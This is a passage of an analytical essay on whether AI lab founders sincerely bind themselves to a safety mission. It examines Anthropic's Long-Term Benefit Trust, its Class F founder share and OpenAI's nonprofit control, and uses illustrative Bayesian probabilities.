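Anthropic's charter left the Trust with less power than its four board seats implied. Fried and Reiter found that, before the offering, some board decisions could require the support of either 61% of the directors or the director elected by investors. The Trust's four directors made up only 57% of the board, so they could block these decisions but not necessarily make them alone. Outsiders could not tell which decisions the rule covered, because the list was in an unpublished agreement with investors.

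These explanations account for most of what OpenAI's founders did, but only part of what Anthropic's founders did. An ambitious founder would find a trust attractive if it improved their reputation and had friendly trustees, but a purely advisory board would have offered the same benefits without the founders giving up any board seats.

### Rare compared with whom?

How rare giving up control appears depends on which founders are compared. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where people who choose their own successors can override investors for the sake of a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out Bosch, Patagonia and Mozilla because those companies have no investors of the kind they mean, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk because the bodies that control them want them to make money.

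By one account, only Ben & Jerry's and Anthropic deliberately chose this arrangement. At Ben & Jerry's, the independent directors were there to restrain the new owner, Unilever, rather than the founders. That would make Anthropic the only known company whose founders deliberately put such a body over themselves while they were still running it.

This uniqueness is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any company becomes unique if it is described in enough detail. Fried and Reiter's definition suits their purpose of warning investors about conflicts with a mission. It is less useful for judging founders' motives, because a comparison group of one does not show how often committed founders make the same choice.

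Under a broader definition, giving up control is more common and the motives for it are more varied. That definition includes Denmark's foundation-owned companies, some of whose founders were avoiding tax or had nobody to succeed them. Of the nine AI labs whose founders recently had a choice, two (22%) count as having ceded control.

The 22% rate limits how strongly ceding control can indicate that a founder is committed. If 10% of AI founders were committed, at most 45% of those who ceded control could be, even if every committed founder had done so. But 10% may be too low, since several of these founders were worried about dangerous AI before they started a lab. If 30% were committed, everyone who ceded control could be. The 22% is also unreliable because it comes from only nine labs.

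The fairest comparison is with founders who had control to give away and a practical way to do it. That group excludes the many founders who lose control of their boards to investors before they can make this choice, and American founders whom tax law discouraged from using a foundation. Ceding control would look somewhat less rare within that group, although nobody has counted its members.

### Later choices as fresh evidence

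Founders keep making decisions after they set up a structure, and each one can change the probability that they are committed. OpenAI's proposal in December 2024 to end its nonprofit's control was one such decision. Suppose a lab's leaders start with the 53% probability from the invented example, and uncommitted leaders are three times as likely as committed ones to propose such a change. The probability that the leaders are committed then falls to 27%.

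OpenAI later dropped the proposal, but this should not raise the figure much, because people reveal less about their intentions when they have little choice. Two attorneys general had objected to the proposal, and Fried and Reiter think that OpenAI's origins as a nonprofit made such a change difficult.

Anthropic's founders let the Trust's power grow even as the company became far more valuable. The charter originally gave the Trust the right to elect three of five directors in May 2027 or once the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 alone, so its fundraising brought the date forward by more than a year. The founders did not use the company's success to delay the transfer, although the trustees were slow to use their rights.

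Other evidence from the same period is less favourable. In February 2026 Anthropic relaxed a policy of pausing work on models that it might classify as dangerous. It said it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a model that was as good or better, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Fried and Reiter cite. Commercial pressure may have prompted the change, but a committed founder could also believe that a pause by one company achieves nothing.

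On Anthropic's first day of trading, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make its models safe. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A chief executive who expected to bend could have said the same thing. Delays that cost the company money are much better evidence, because an uncommitted founder has a strong reason to avoid them. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors apply a similar test by asking whether the authority to pause a release remains after the company misses a revenue target.

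### Two readings of the Class F share

The Class F share, which gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the general vote, is the hardest of these choices to interpret. Popular AI notes that it could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns, but also concentrates authority in a small group whose views on safety may shape Claude for years.

On a less flattering reading, the founders gave up control when they had little to lose by it and took some of it back once it was valuable. They gave themselves a guaranteed majority of the general vote when Anthropic was about to be worth more than a trillion dollars. They also gained power over the Trust's survival. According to NPR, dissolving it requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of stockholders with voting rights.

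Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that if the trustees wanted to delay a model for more safety tests, the founders and employees could ally against them and "neutralize their control rights". The threat alone might make the trustees back down.

The same rule also supports the more flattering reading. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority could use the kill switch without the founders' agreement. Fried and Reiter noted in May 2026 that the founders each held slightly less than 2% of the company, which could make such a majority harder to reach. But they expected new investment or a public offering to dilute those shares, which would have made it easier for investors to remove the Trust. Under the rule that NPR describes, investors need all seven founders to agree, so a single founder who believes in the Trust can block its removal.

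The share's terms help in choosing between these readings. To protect the mission from public investors, the founders needed the power to block mergers, charter changes and attempts to dissolve the Trust. They also took the right to elect three directors. They did not need that right to keep investors from controlling the company, because the Trust already elected the other four.

However, the founders took less than they might have wanted if power were their only aim. The Trust kept its four seats, and the Class F share pays no dividends. The founders can also give away most of their ordinary stock without losing their majority. That would suit someone who wants to donate a fortune, but also someone who wants to keep power while owning little stock, so it is weak evidence of their intentions.

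Bayes' rule can quantify this disagreement. The earlier invented probability of 53% that a founder is committed falls to 43% if 60% of committed founders and 90% of uncommitted ones would have created a share like this. It rises to 62.5% if 60% of committed founders and 40% of uncommitted ones would have done so.

The first pair of numbers seems more realistic, because almost any founder who enjoys power would want the extra votes. The Class F share is therefore some, but not strong, evidence against the founders' commitment to being bound, since committed founders had good reasons to want it too. It is better evidence that they trust their own judgement more than public investors', and perhaps more than the trustees'.

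### Committed founders may want to keep control

Some committed founders may decide that they are the best people to protect the mission. Page made a version of this argument when Google went public in 2004. The belief is convenient for anyone who enjoys being in charge, but it can still be sincere and correct.

Fried and Reiter give such founders a better argument. Critics usually worry that bodies like the Trust will give in to investors and do too little. Fried and Reiter think these bodies can also do too much, because nobody can hold them to account and there is no simple measure of whether they are serving humanity. During the crisis of November 2023, one OpenAI director told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. Instead, Altman came back, and several of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers eventually left for ventures that could compete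 with it.

Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI's board, like that of Ben & Jerry's, harmed investors and achieved the opposite of its mission. Their verdict is harsh, since a more skilful board might have kept the employees' support. But founders who watched these events could reasonably have decided not to risk giving up control.

Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman from OpenAI, and Murati briefly served as interim chief executive afterward. Neither has announced a disinterested body with power over the board of their own lab. They may have concluded that such bodies are unreliable, or they may have wanted control themselves. The public information about their companies' voting rules can't show which.

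A committed founder might also think that giving up control would achieve little. Fried and Reiter argue that a restrained company does not do much for society if unrestrained rivals quickly take up the profitable projects it abandons.

Keeping control is therefore very weak evidence against commitment. In the first version of the invented example, 95% of committed founders and 99.5% of the others keep control, so learning that a founder has kept it lowers the probability of commitment only from 10% to 9.6%. Other choices can be more informative. Musk could have kept xAI's status as a benefit corporation without giving up any votes, so the company's decision to drop it is better evidence about its commitment to a public purpose than his voting majority.

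### Sincere founders and weak structures

Founders can sincerely want a mission to bind them and still build an arrangement that doesn't. Anthropic regarded the Trust as "a kind of modest experiment", according to Morley and colleagues. A cautious founder may well want a way out of an untested arrangement, but that way out is still available later, when the founder is under more pressure or has had a change of mind.

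Employees may be the greatest source of that pressure. A chapter on AI companies in the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Developments — Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes employees with stock as "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than about the social mission. According to Fried and Reiter, it concludes that a drift towards profit may be "inevitable". Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion of its equity at the time of the offering, according to NPR, or about $44 million each on average. A safety decision that hurt the share price could cost many of them millions of dollars in a day.

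Employees would not necessarily oppose the decision. Many joined Anthropic because of its mission, and people who already have tens of millions of dollars can afford to put it first. But the founders' intentions in 2023 cannot determine what thousands of employees will do, and the Trust's directors would find it hard to run the company without them.

A structure can also bind people who no longer want it to, as OpenAI's leaders found when they tried to end the nonprofit's control.
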